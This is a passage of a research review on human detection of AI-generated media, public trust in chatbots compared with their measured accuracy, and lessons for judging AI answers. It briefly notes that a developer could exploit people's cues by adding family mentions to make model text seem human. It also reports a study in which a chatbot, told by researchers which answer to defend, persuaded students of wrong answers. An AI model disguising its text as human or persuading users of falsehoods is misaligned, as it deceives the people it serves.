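|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 22% | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| After training | 79% | 37% | 1.15 | −0.24 |
| After a break instead | 58% | 22% | 0.99 | 0.29 |

Training made people much more suspicious but only slightly better at telling real faces from fake ones. If calling a real face fake is as bad as calling a fake face real, trained people would do better than untrained people only where at least 42% of faces are fake. Fakes may be that common among the profile pictures in a fraud investigation, but that is unlikely in a family's photo album.

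The result differed between two kinds of generator. Some AI-generated faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. For these, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. The others came from a diffusion model, the kind of generator that made most AI art in the early 2020s. People recognised 89% of these before training and 95% afterwards, but d′ stayed at about 2.0, so greater suspicion explains the whole increase. This is weak evidence about either design, because each half of the test had only four faces of each kind.

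Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson in spotting faces made by a newer GAN. It pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave people feedback on ten practice faces. Without the lesson, ordinary participants recognised 31% of the AI faces and had a d′ of −0.49, meaning they called AI faces real more often than real ones. Others who took the lesson recognised 51% and had a d′ of −0.07, so the lesson removed that tendency but left people no better than guessing. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, improved from a d′ of about 0 to 0.74.

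None of these trials taught people with one generator's flaws and then tested them on a newer generator. The nearest evidence comes from morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces. According to Gray and colleagues, training worked in a 2018 study whose photos still had blurred hair and jawlines, but failed in a 2019 study that removed such flaws and taught people to look for smooth skin instead. Training on visible flaws therefore probably carries over to a new generator only if that generator still produces them.

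The benefits may not last long either. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), people who had read tips recognised 80% of deepfake pictures, significantly more than a control group. After two weeks they recognised 76% and were no longer significantly better than the control group. However, Gray and colleagues mention another course whose effect lasted at least 20 days.

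### Voices and text

People recognise AI voices somewhat more often than chance, but not reliably. Mai and colleagues (2023) found that listeners recognised AI-made speech 73% of the time, and that hearing examples first helped only a little. In a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, which used newer clones of real people's voices, listeners recognised about 60%. The tests differed too much for the drop to be good evidence of a trend.

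The best-known study of text is *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023). Its 4,600 participants judged whether people or AI had written profiles for job, dating and home-rental sites, and were right only 50% to 52% of the time. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) recounts that they took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, which made their judgments predictable enough to exploit. For example, a developer could make a model's text seem more human by adding a few sentences about family. Participants also associated grammatical errors with AI, according to *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), although language models by then made few of them.

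Later results are mixed. *Beauty Is Human* cites a survey of 3,002 people in three countries in which most participants were guessing whether text, pictures and sound were made by AI. But Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often used chatbots for writing were excellent at recognizing AI-generated text. The majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They relied on words that AI overused and on broader qualities such as formality and lack of originality.

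Visible signs can work very well for people who keep up with them, but individual words go out of date quickly. "Delve" became a famous sign of AI writing in early 2024, and Geng and Trotta (2025) found that its use in research abstracts began to fall soon afterwards.

### When a taught sign is missing

Someone who has learned to look for a sign and doesn't find it may take its absence as proof that the item is genuine, become suspicious of everything, or stop using the sign. No known experiment has compared these outcomes directly, but there is some evidence for each.

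The clearest evidence of false reassurance comes from warning labels. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people believed the unlabeled headlines slightly more than they otherwise would have. Internet users also learned to trust the padlock in a browser's address bar, which shows only that a connection is encrypted. When Google announced in 2023 that it would replace the icon in Chrome, it said that nearly all phishing sites displayed it. In Google's own research, only 11% of people understood exactly what the padlock meant.

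When participants in Tan and colleagues' study explained why they thought a picture was real, 14% of their explanations said little more than that nothing looked wrong. AI models gave this reason much more often. GPT-5.1 gave it for 96% of the pictures it called real, and it recognised only 1.5% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. It never called a real photograph fake, so all its errors came from accepting fakes without obvious flaws.

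But in the training trials, false reassurance does not seem to be the main effect of a new lesson. If it were, people should have become worse at catching fakes without obvious flaws. Instead, Rehman and colleagues' participants caught far more of the GAN faces that had fooled most of them before training. In Gray and colleagues' test of single faces, training made ordinary participants less accurate on only nine of the 80 AI faces, and some of those declines were probably due to chance.

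There is better evidence that lessons make people more suspicious in general, at least right afterward. Rehman and colleagues' participants called many more real faces fake after training. Even without training, Tan and colleagues' participants called 51% of real receipts fake, often because of creases, warped paper or badly aligned text, which are normal on real receipts. They knew that some of the pictures were fake, which probably made them look harder for faults than they would at home. Lessons do not always increase suspicion, though, since the written deepfake tips did not make people doubt real pictures more.

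There is less evidence that people drop a sign once it stops working. In Kim and colleagues' reanalysis, 43% of participants said they had looked at the eyes. These people were less accurate than others of the same age and sex using the same kind of device, and so were those who had looked for abnormal text. Only attention to texture was associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 percentage points. People who found the test hard may have looked at the eyes because they saw no better sign, so this doesn't prove that the eyes misled them. But it shows that many people still use signs that don't help them.

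People need to find out that a sign has failed before they have good reason to drop it. Someone who accepts a fake portrait online usually never learns that it was fake, and even the people who repeated Pavão's test improved little. People may stop using more signs because they forget them than because they learn that the signs have failed. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level four or five months after training. But some of the inoculation studies suggest that people may forget the details and remain suspicious.

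### The case for teaching signs anyway

Visible signs are quick to teach. Gray and colleagues' lesson took five minutes, including feedback, and few other lessons that short would improve people's ability to tell real from fake.

Visible signs also still catch careless fakes, because people who make fakes don't always use the best generator. Tan and colleagues' untrained participants recognised more than 80% of the pictures from two of the six generators tested. A sign can be worth teaching even when most fakes lack it, if it is rare in real items. In the invented example, a picture with malformed hands had an 83% chance of being fake when only a fifth of fakes had them.

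Teachers can also update the signs they teach, and Rehman and colleagues expect that their own guidelines will need updating. But although a school can quickly replace a slide about hands, it cannot easily reach the pupils who saw the old one in 2023.

Software may take over some of the work of detecting AI images. Kim and colleagues tested AI models on the same portraits that people had judged. In June 2026 the best models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties, but gpt-5.6-sol, released in July, scored 92.8%. Another new model, claude-fable-5, recognised every AI portrait but also called 23% of the real photographs AI-made, so people who relied on it would doubt many genuine pictures.

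These defences work best if learners treat a sign as a reason for doubt without treating its absence as a reason for trust. This is easy to say in a lesson, but none of these trials tested whether learners remember it.

### From fakes to chatbot errors

Scammers have a reason to avoid any sign that the public learns to recognise, but chatbot developers have no such reason to hide errors. Publicity would therefore probably make a sign of chatbot errors useless more slowly than it did with signs of phishing. Image generators are a closer comparison, because their developers fixed hands and lettering mainly to give customers better pictures.

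Participants in the detection tests also had to judge who or what had made something by looking at it, usually without any way to check. Chatbot users instead want to know whether an answer is true, and they can often look it up. Poor results at recognising AI faces therefore don't show that people would fail to catch an invented citation if they searched for it. Most wrong answers in text also never had a visible sign. The comparison with chatbot errors is strongest for pictures with labels, such as the Charleston map.

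An AI-made portrait is still AI-made however good it looks, but a chatbot that stops making obvious errors may also be right more often. Suppose that 20% of an old model's answers are wrong, and that 80% of the wrong answers look garbled but only 1% of the right ones do. An answer that looks clean then has about a 5% chance of being wrong. If a new model gets 2% of answers wrong and almost none of its errors look garbled, a clean answer has about a 2% chance of being wrong. A learner who trusts clean answers as much as before is then safer, even though the sign no longer works. But if the new model gets 10% wrong, a clean answer has about a 10% chance of being wrong. The same learner will then accept about two and a half times as many wrong answers as before, even though the new model makes half as many errors.

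## Do surveys show the public trusting chatbots too little or too much?

Most people tell pollsters they have limited trust in AI, but more of them use it every year. The large surveys cannot show whether this trust is too low or too high, because they ask what people think of chatbots without testing how often the chatbots are right. A few smaller studies that do both suggest that people can be too pessimistic about chatbots in general and still too ready to believe the answer they are given.

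### What people say

Recent survey estimates of trust in AI range from 9% to 53%, mainly because the surveys ask different questions. Three are American: a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, reported by AI Directory (2026); *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press helps run; and Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on a survey of 5,153 adults.

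The others are international. The *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, covers about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) analyses a larger survey, which reached nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to Press Gazette (2026). Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG.

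| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Americans | How often they trust AI-generated information | 21% most or almost all of the time |
| AP-NORC, July to August 2026 | Americans | How confident they are that AI information is reliable and factual | 9% extremely or very |
| Reuters Institute, early 2026 | People in 48 markets | Whether they trust news from chatbots | 20% do |
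| Reuters Institute, June to July 2025 | People in six countries who had seen AI search answers | Whether they trust those answers | 50% do |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Americans who had seen AI search summaries | How much they trust the information | 53% at least some, including 6% a lot |
| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | People in 47 countries | "How willing are you to trust" generative AI | 44% at least somewhat |

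A journalist could use the Pew result to report either that most Americans trust AI summaries or that hardly any trust them a lot. The two highest figures in the table come from people who had seen the product they were asked about. General questions about AI are also answered by people who have never used a chatbot, and they lower the average.

### Trust while models improved

Gillespie and colleagues have the best evidence of change, because they asked the same questions in 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw them as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Worry about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most sharply in Japan, from 43% to 21%.

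So people seem to have lost trust in AI while it was improving. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, and people probably had different systems in mind when asked about "AI" two years later. The measure of trustworthiness also combines technical ability with safety and ethics, which people rate differently. In the latest survey, 65% had faith in AI's ability to give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought it safe and ethical. Trust may therefore have fallen more because of fears about privacy or fake videos than because of doubts about accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues think people had learned more about AI's limitations by using it, which is plausible, though the figures don't show it.

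The questions that pollsters have repeated up to 2026 are less directly about accuracy. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). According to Gallup (2026), 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 believe that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. People could hold that view because they think chatbots are unreliable, or because they think chatbots are good enough to take people's jobs.

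Pollsters have tracked use of AI more often than trust in it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), for example, draws on three surveys of AI use in 2025, but only the last, in November, covered trust in the information AI provides.

Even if a survey repeated the same question about accuracy every year, chatbot users' answers could shift because different people were using chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 data, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. If 10% of people used chatbots, and another 20% then started using them but remained as sceptical as non-users, trust among users would fall from 44% to 26% without anyone changing their mind.

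### Why people use tools they say they don't trust

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults now use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and that 24% use them daily. The earlier survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and the later one asked whether they ever do. That change should if anything have lowered the figure, so the rise is probably real. Adults under 30 are among the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and among the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48%).

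The surveys appear to conflict partly because the people who distrust chatbots and the people who use them are often different people. Trust and use are both low for news. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a May Gallup poll in which 57% of Americans said they never use AI for news, and only 7% said they rely on it a great deal or a fair amount. AP-NORC's survey also found low use of chatbots for news, though it rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

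But many people use chatbots for things that matter while doubting the answers. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025, of whom 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Among people who used chatbots for this, 48% called the information highly convenient to get, but only 18% called it highly accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Yet when Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, 47% of people who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% found it somewhat helpful.

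These answers are compatible if people want something quick that is good enough. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right four times out of five might tell a pollster they trust it only some of the time, and still sensibly accept its suggestions for dinner. One person told the Reuters Institute they trusted AI search answers because the results were fast and "usually close to what I'm looking for". Others said they treated AI as a first pass on subjects such as health and politics, then looked elsewhere.

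People also see AI answers without seeking them out. In the same six countries, 54% had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, but only 34% had used a standalone tool such as ChatGPT. Someone who never uses a chatbot may still read an AI answer at the top of a results page and act on it.

People who distrust chatbots in general can also easily forget their doubts when a particular answer looks sensible, as many of Li and colleagues' students did before their lesson on hallucinations.

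### How often people check

People's own accounts suggest that checking AI answers is common but far from routine. Among those who had seen AI search answers in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 33% said they always or often clicked on the links, 37% sometimes and 28% rarely or never. People who trusted the answers were more likely to say they clicked (46%) than people who distrusted them (20%). Those who trusted the answers may have wanted to read more about the subject, or they may have come to trust the answers after finding that the sources agreed.

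The true rate of clicking is probably much lower. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of their visits to pages with an AI summary. If a third of people really clicked at least half the time, the figure would be at least 16%. The Reuters Institute considers its results broadly in line with tracking data of this kind, but the gap seems too large for that. The two studies covered different countries, and people could also check a summary by clicking on an ordinary search result, but neither difference seems likely to explain the gap.

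Chatbot users may check news more than they check ordinary searches. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original story. They were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. These users tend to be unusually interested in news, and their behavior is also self-reported.

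Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The first figure includes people who skipped this check once as well as people who always skip it, so it shows that unchecked reliance is widespread, but not how much of the work it affects.

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 crowdworkers about what they did with health information. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for it, 12 cross-checked the information and 30 followed the advice, so at least 18 followed advice they had not cross-checked. People cross-checked information from search engines, health websites, forums and social media more often than information from chatbots, and they also followed it more often. Many chatbot users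 may have asked out of curiosity, without planning to act on the answer.

Checking takes skill as well as time. AP-NORC found that only 20% of Americans think it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Someone in the other 80% might distrust an answer, not know how to check it, and use it anyway.

### Beliefs compared with measured accuracy

Of the large surveys, Quinnipiac's comes closest to asking for an error rate. Asked how often they can trust AI, 76% of Americans chose "some of the time" or "hardly ever". They were probably too pessimistic if they had simple factual questions in mind. Google's AI Overviews got about 9% of short factual questions wrong in February 2026, so "most of the time" would be a fair answer for that task. But some respondents may have been thinking of fake pictures on social media, or of harder tasks on which chatbots fail far more often.

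Experiments can ask people about a specific set of questions, which makes clear what they are judging. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths study, people overrated ChatGPT on the easiest questions and underrated it on the hardest, expecting it to get only 65% of those right. A current model would get nearly all of the study's questions right, so anyone with the same expectations would now underrate it by about 30 percentage points on the hardest ones.

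In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who read no warning both underrated the AI system and relied on it too much. They slightly overestimated its error rate but still followed more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations.

People tend to trust chatbots too much, though, when they judge particular answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

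*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for medical questions. Its 300 participants read answers from doctors and from a language model, some of which physicians had judged inaccurate. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and said they would be inclined to follow them. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 18% of people who use chatbots for health information call it highly accurate, unless people rate AI health information in general differently from individual answers.

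People may well distrust AI in general but still trust the individual answers a chatbot gives them. A question about AI in general reminds them of well-known failures, job losses and fake videos, while a chatbot's answer is a few fluent paragraphs, usually with no sign of a mistake. If this explanation is right, whether the public trusts chatbots too little or too much depends on which kind of trust is measured, and a lesson that lowered people's general opinion of AI could leave their judgement of individual answers largely unchanged. The evidence is still thin, since these experiments differ in their tasks and in what they asked people to judge.

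This evidence is also out of date. The maths experiment used GPT-3.5, and Steyvers and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-4o. None of this shows how well people judge the models of late 2026, or whether people who pay for the best models judge them better than people who use free ones. Pew asks which brand of chatbot people use but not which version, and Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who use AI at work choose free, public tools. A pollster could measure how well people judge their own chatbots fairly cheaply by showing them 20 questions, asking how many their usual chatbot would get right, and then putting the questions to the same version of that chatbot.

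### Could error demonstrations explain low trust?

Surveys point to several possible explanations for low trust in AI besides lessons and viral screenshots that show it failing. Doubts about accuracy are only one of them.

Gottfried and colleagues asked the people who don't use chatbots why not:

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
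| "I don't trust them to give accurate information" | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Accuracy is a serious concern for three-quarters of these people, but the survey had no question about where that concern came from. They may have tried a chatbot and noticed a mistake, read about chatbots inventing court cases, or seen a demonstration in a class.

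Dislike of AI companies seems to be separate from distrust of chatbots' answers. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats had about equally little confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans. Both groups use chatbots at almost the same rate, so different experiences of errors probably didn't cause the gap. The parties trusted the information itself about equally in August 2025, when 54% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats had at least some trust in AI search summaries. A poll about companies can therefore reflect a political change unrelated to whether people believe the answers.

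Fear for jobs may also reduce trust in AI. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* links the latest Bentley University and Gallup survey to growing concern about job losses. In the survey, 39% of Americans said that AI does more harm than good, and 31% did not trust businesses at all to use it responsibly. Better models would increase this fear and could therefore lower trust in AI.

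How personal experience of errors affects trust is harder to assess. Pew Research Center found that 45% of Americans who often get health information from chatbots call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who get it less often. Heavy users have presumably seen more errors, but they have also seen more good answers, and people put off by an error have mostly stopped being heavy users.

The one large survey here that asked about training suggests that lessons about AI aren't the cause of low trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with some AI training or education reported more trust in AI than people without it. Training was also more common in emerging economies, where 57% of people were willing to trust AI, than in advanced ones, where 39% were. This doesn't show that training raises trust, because enthusiasts are more likely to sign up for a course. Many courses also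 teach people how to use AI rather than when to doubt it.

Lessons are also unlikely to have caused the fall between 2022 and 2024. Even if a lesson cut willingness to rely on AI by 20 percentage points, it would have had to reach 45% of people to produce the average fall of nine points. Across all 47 countries surveyed, only 39% of people had received any AI training. Absurd errors in the news and on social media reach many more people than lessons do and could have had a larger effect, but the survey did not measure who had seen them.

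A real effect of lessons could also easily go unnoticed in a national survey. If 5% of adults took a lesson that lowered their trust by 20 points, trust nationwide would fall by one point, which is less than the 1.6-point margin of error in Pew's February survey.

To isolate the effect, researchers would need to know who had seen which demonstration and when. A school district gradually introducing a lesson with such a demonstration could choose at random which schools get it first, and ask pupils in all its schools the same questions before and after. Researchers would have to measure trust in a chatbot's accuracy separately from concerns about privacy and jobs and dislike of companies, and ask pupils to estimate a particular chatbot's score on a fixed set of problems. Detecting a fall in trust from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 pupils in each group, and more in practice, because pupils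 at the same school tend to resemble one another. Researchers could repeat the survey after the next model came out to see whether pupils who had taken the lesson were slower to raise their estimates.

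## What kind of lesson would still work with better models?

A lesson will last longer if it doesn't depend on an AI tool failing in front of the class. Pupils can learn how to check an answer, when checking is worthwhile, and how to find out whether a tool has changed. Researchers have tested several ways of teaching some of these skills, but most had small effects, and some made people more suspicious without making them better at telling accurate from inaccurate information.

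### Practice on right and wrong answers

The most direct replacement for an error demonstration is practice in which pupils judge a mixture of right and subtly wrong answers, and find out after each one whether they judged it correctly. In theory this should make them better at telling the two apart, because they also learn when they have rejected a right answer.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a version of this with 234 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. Each person judged ten reviews, practiced on eight more, and then judged another ten. For each review in the two sets of ten, people answered alone, saw an AI system's verdict with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. During the practice, 177 people "debugged" the AI by correcting its highlights and saying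 whether its verdict was right, and they got immediate feedback on both. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

The table shows how the people who debugged the AI responded when it contradicted their first answer:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 64% | 61% |
| Rejected right advice | 62% | 70% |

Participants who did the debugging became no better at resisting wrong advice, and they rejected more of the right advice. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, although the AI was right 80% of the time. The control group's results did not differ significantly from theirs, so the debugging may not have caused the fall. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study and may have been tired.

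The mix of examples may also have done some harm. The AI was right about 80% of the reviews in the main task, but only four of the eight in the practice. People already believed it was right only about 60% of the time, and the practice gave them no reason to raise that estimate. Among those who saw the AI's wrong verdicts first, acceptance of correct advice that contradicted their own judgment fell from 43% to 29%. A lesson that opens with an error demonstration also shows errors first, though the differences between orders were not statistically significant.

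People can also learn from feedback how far to trust a chatbot without learning which of its answers to trust. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot and learned the correct answer after each. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to defend, and on the last question it always disagreed with the student. It changed the minds of 95% of students if it had been right all four times before, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. The students responded to its record, but the chatbot was no less persuasive when it defended a wrong answer (82%) than a right one (76%).

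The French workshop had better results, perhaps because it taught a routine, though it produced no significant gain in discrimination. Clerc and colleagues had pupils practise on topics unrelated to the later science problems, so the routine carried over to new material for at least two days.

A larger trial has finished but has no posted results. AEA RCT Registry's *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026) describes 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China, half of whom learned a five-step decision routine over four weekly 45-minute sessions. The test mixed good advice with factual errors, overlooked constraints, advice that didn't fit the person's values, and cases with too little information to decide. These cases are much closer to what chatbot users face than a garbled map is. One concern is that 17 of the 120 students who used AI without the routine didn't take the test,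 compared with six of the 120 who used AI with it.

### Checking against independent sources

Lateral reading, the method in the Day of AI lesson, began with observations of professional fact-checkers, who check what other sources say about an unfamiliar website before spending time on it. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts this with checklists such as the CRAAP test, which has students examine a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A fluent chatbot answer can seem sound on a close reading and still be false, so lateral reading should work better than a checklist for chatbots.

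Common Sense's *How to SIFT with AI* applies a related method, devised by Mike Caulfield, to an AI-written article with real-looking citations. Pupils trace the article's claims to their origins. They may use AI to help verify a claim, but they learn not to accept its answer without checking.

The evidence from schools is fairly good for teaching that lasts several lessons. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) trained high school teachers in an urban district to give six one-hour lessons over three months. These teachers' 271 students improved significantly more at judging online content than 228 students in regular classes. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report that students used lateral reading more after a similar course, which 2,278 Canadian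 students completed.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to judge sources. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small loss to a gain of more than one standard deviation.

Shorter lessons have done less well. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults, some of whom learned to investigate news outlets and others to search for evidence about particular claims. Both lessons slightly improved discernment, though not all the gains were statistically significant. Two weeks later, neither group was distinguishable from the control group, partly because the control group had improved too.

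That trial's results on suspicion are still encouraging. Teaching lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, teaching people to search for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones, and the researchers found no evidence that either lesson backfired. An error demonstration can hardly raise trust in trustworthy sources, because it gives learners no way to confirm that something is true.

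None of these trials tested people on chatbot answers. Pupils can look up the reputation of a website's publisher, but a chatbot's reputation is little help in judging whether a particular sentence is true. They would have to check the claim itself, so the German search lesson is the closer example.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. The simplest version makes people commit to an answer before the AI shows its own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared this with two other versions, in which people had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people the AI's advice with an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was greater for people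 who enjoy effortful thinking, so the pupils who most need the step might gain the least from it.

Answering before seeing an AI's suggestion doesn't seem to be enough to help people reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people each answer 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). The suggestions raised their overall accuracy from 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right 78% of the time.

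Everyone in that study answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it immediately. Chen and colleagues then added other kinds of support, and 18 people tried each one. Accuracy rose significantly when people saw the AI's confidence, but not when the AI asked them reflective questions or when they entered their own confidence.

With a very accurate model, answering a question yourself before consulting it could even do harm, because people often reject correct advice that contradicts an answer they have already formed. A rule that they always answer first would create more of these conflicts. The rule makes sense in a maths class, where pupils need to practise the reasoning anyway, but less sense for someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar law.

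### Using sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether features of an answer help people judge it. They gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta, with d′ calculated from the averages:

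| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |

The values are negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept answers. Sources helped them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, an improvement in telling them apart that greater suspicion could not produce.

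Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations in the explanation, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

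Kim and colleagues changed the answers participants saw but didn't give them a lesson. A lesson would have to get people to use sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people did click on a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still gave a wrong answer most of the time, although the sources they opened usually contained accurate, relevant information.

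Easier access to the evidence behind an AI's verdict might help. Warren and colleagues let people open that evidence in the same window as the verdict. Participants overwhelmingly called it the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong.

A source is likely to remain a useful cue for longer than a contradiction. Contradictions are another visible sign of error, and a better model may make fewer of them while still getting facts wrong. But a link is useful only if someone reads the page it leads to. Several participants said the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible, so a lesson that taught pupils to look for links without opening them could increase over-reliance.

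### Error rates with a date and a retest

Another approach is to teach pupils how often a tool is wrong on particular tasks. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people where GPT-3.5 was strong and weak, then asked whether they would use it for various multiple-choice questions. Eighteen became better at predicting when it would fail. The study had no control group, and people saw the same questions before and after the lesson.

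The gains were also uneven. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), similar teaching did not help people answer more questions correctly with the model's assistance; someone who knows the model is likely to be wrong may still not know the right answer.

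A list of weak spots also becomes less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. A pupil who memorised GPT-4o's weak spot would have no warning of the other 89% of its errors.

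Information about reliability can also make people too cautious. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One version showed an average confidence of 80%, and only 26% of the people who used it noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told users about the overconfidence, gave them feedback on each practice photograph and showed them the AI's overall score. 74% of these users recognised the problem. They followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, and their results were no better overall.

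A lesson that gives an error rate should therefore state the task and date it applies to and show pupils how to update it. A class could keep a record of the tool and its version, the date, the type of question, the number of answers checked and the number wrong. Pupils would repeat the test when the version changed, or at the start of each term if the school couldn't tell whether it had. They should reuse some old questions to see whether the model now gets different ones wrong, and add new ones in case it has been trained on the old answers.

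The record should also include the result's uncertainty. If a class checks 40 answers and finds six wrong, the measured error rate is 15%, but the true rate could easily be from 7% to 29%. If it checks 20 answers and finds none wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Classes can pool their results to narrow the range. No known trial has tested whether a retesting routine like this keeps people's trust up to date, although such a routine addresses outdated beliefs more directly than the other approaches do.

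### Reasons to keep the absurd example

An absurd example takes little time and gets a reaction, as the laughter in Charleston showed. It may also help people remember the lesson, but no known trial has compared the effects of absurd and subtle AI errors on attention or memory.

One clear failure is also enough to disprove the belief that AI is never wrong. This matters most for young children and people new to chatbots. It matters less for older pupils, who may already know that chatbots make mistakes and still not check their answers, like many students in the summer course on hallucinations.

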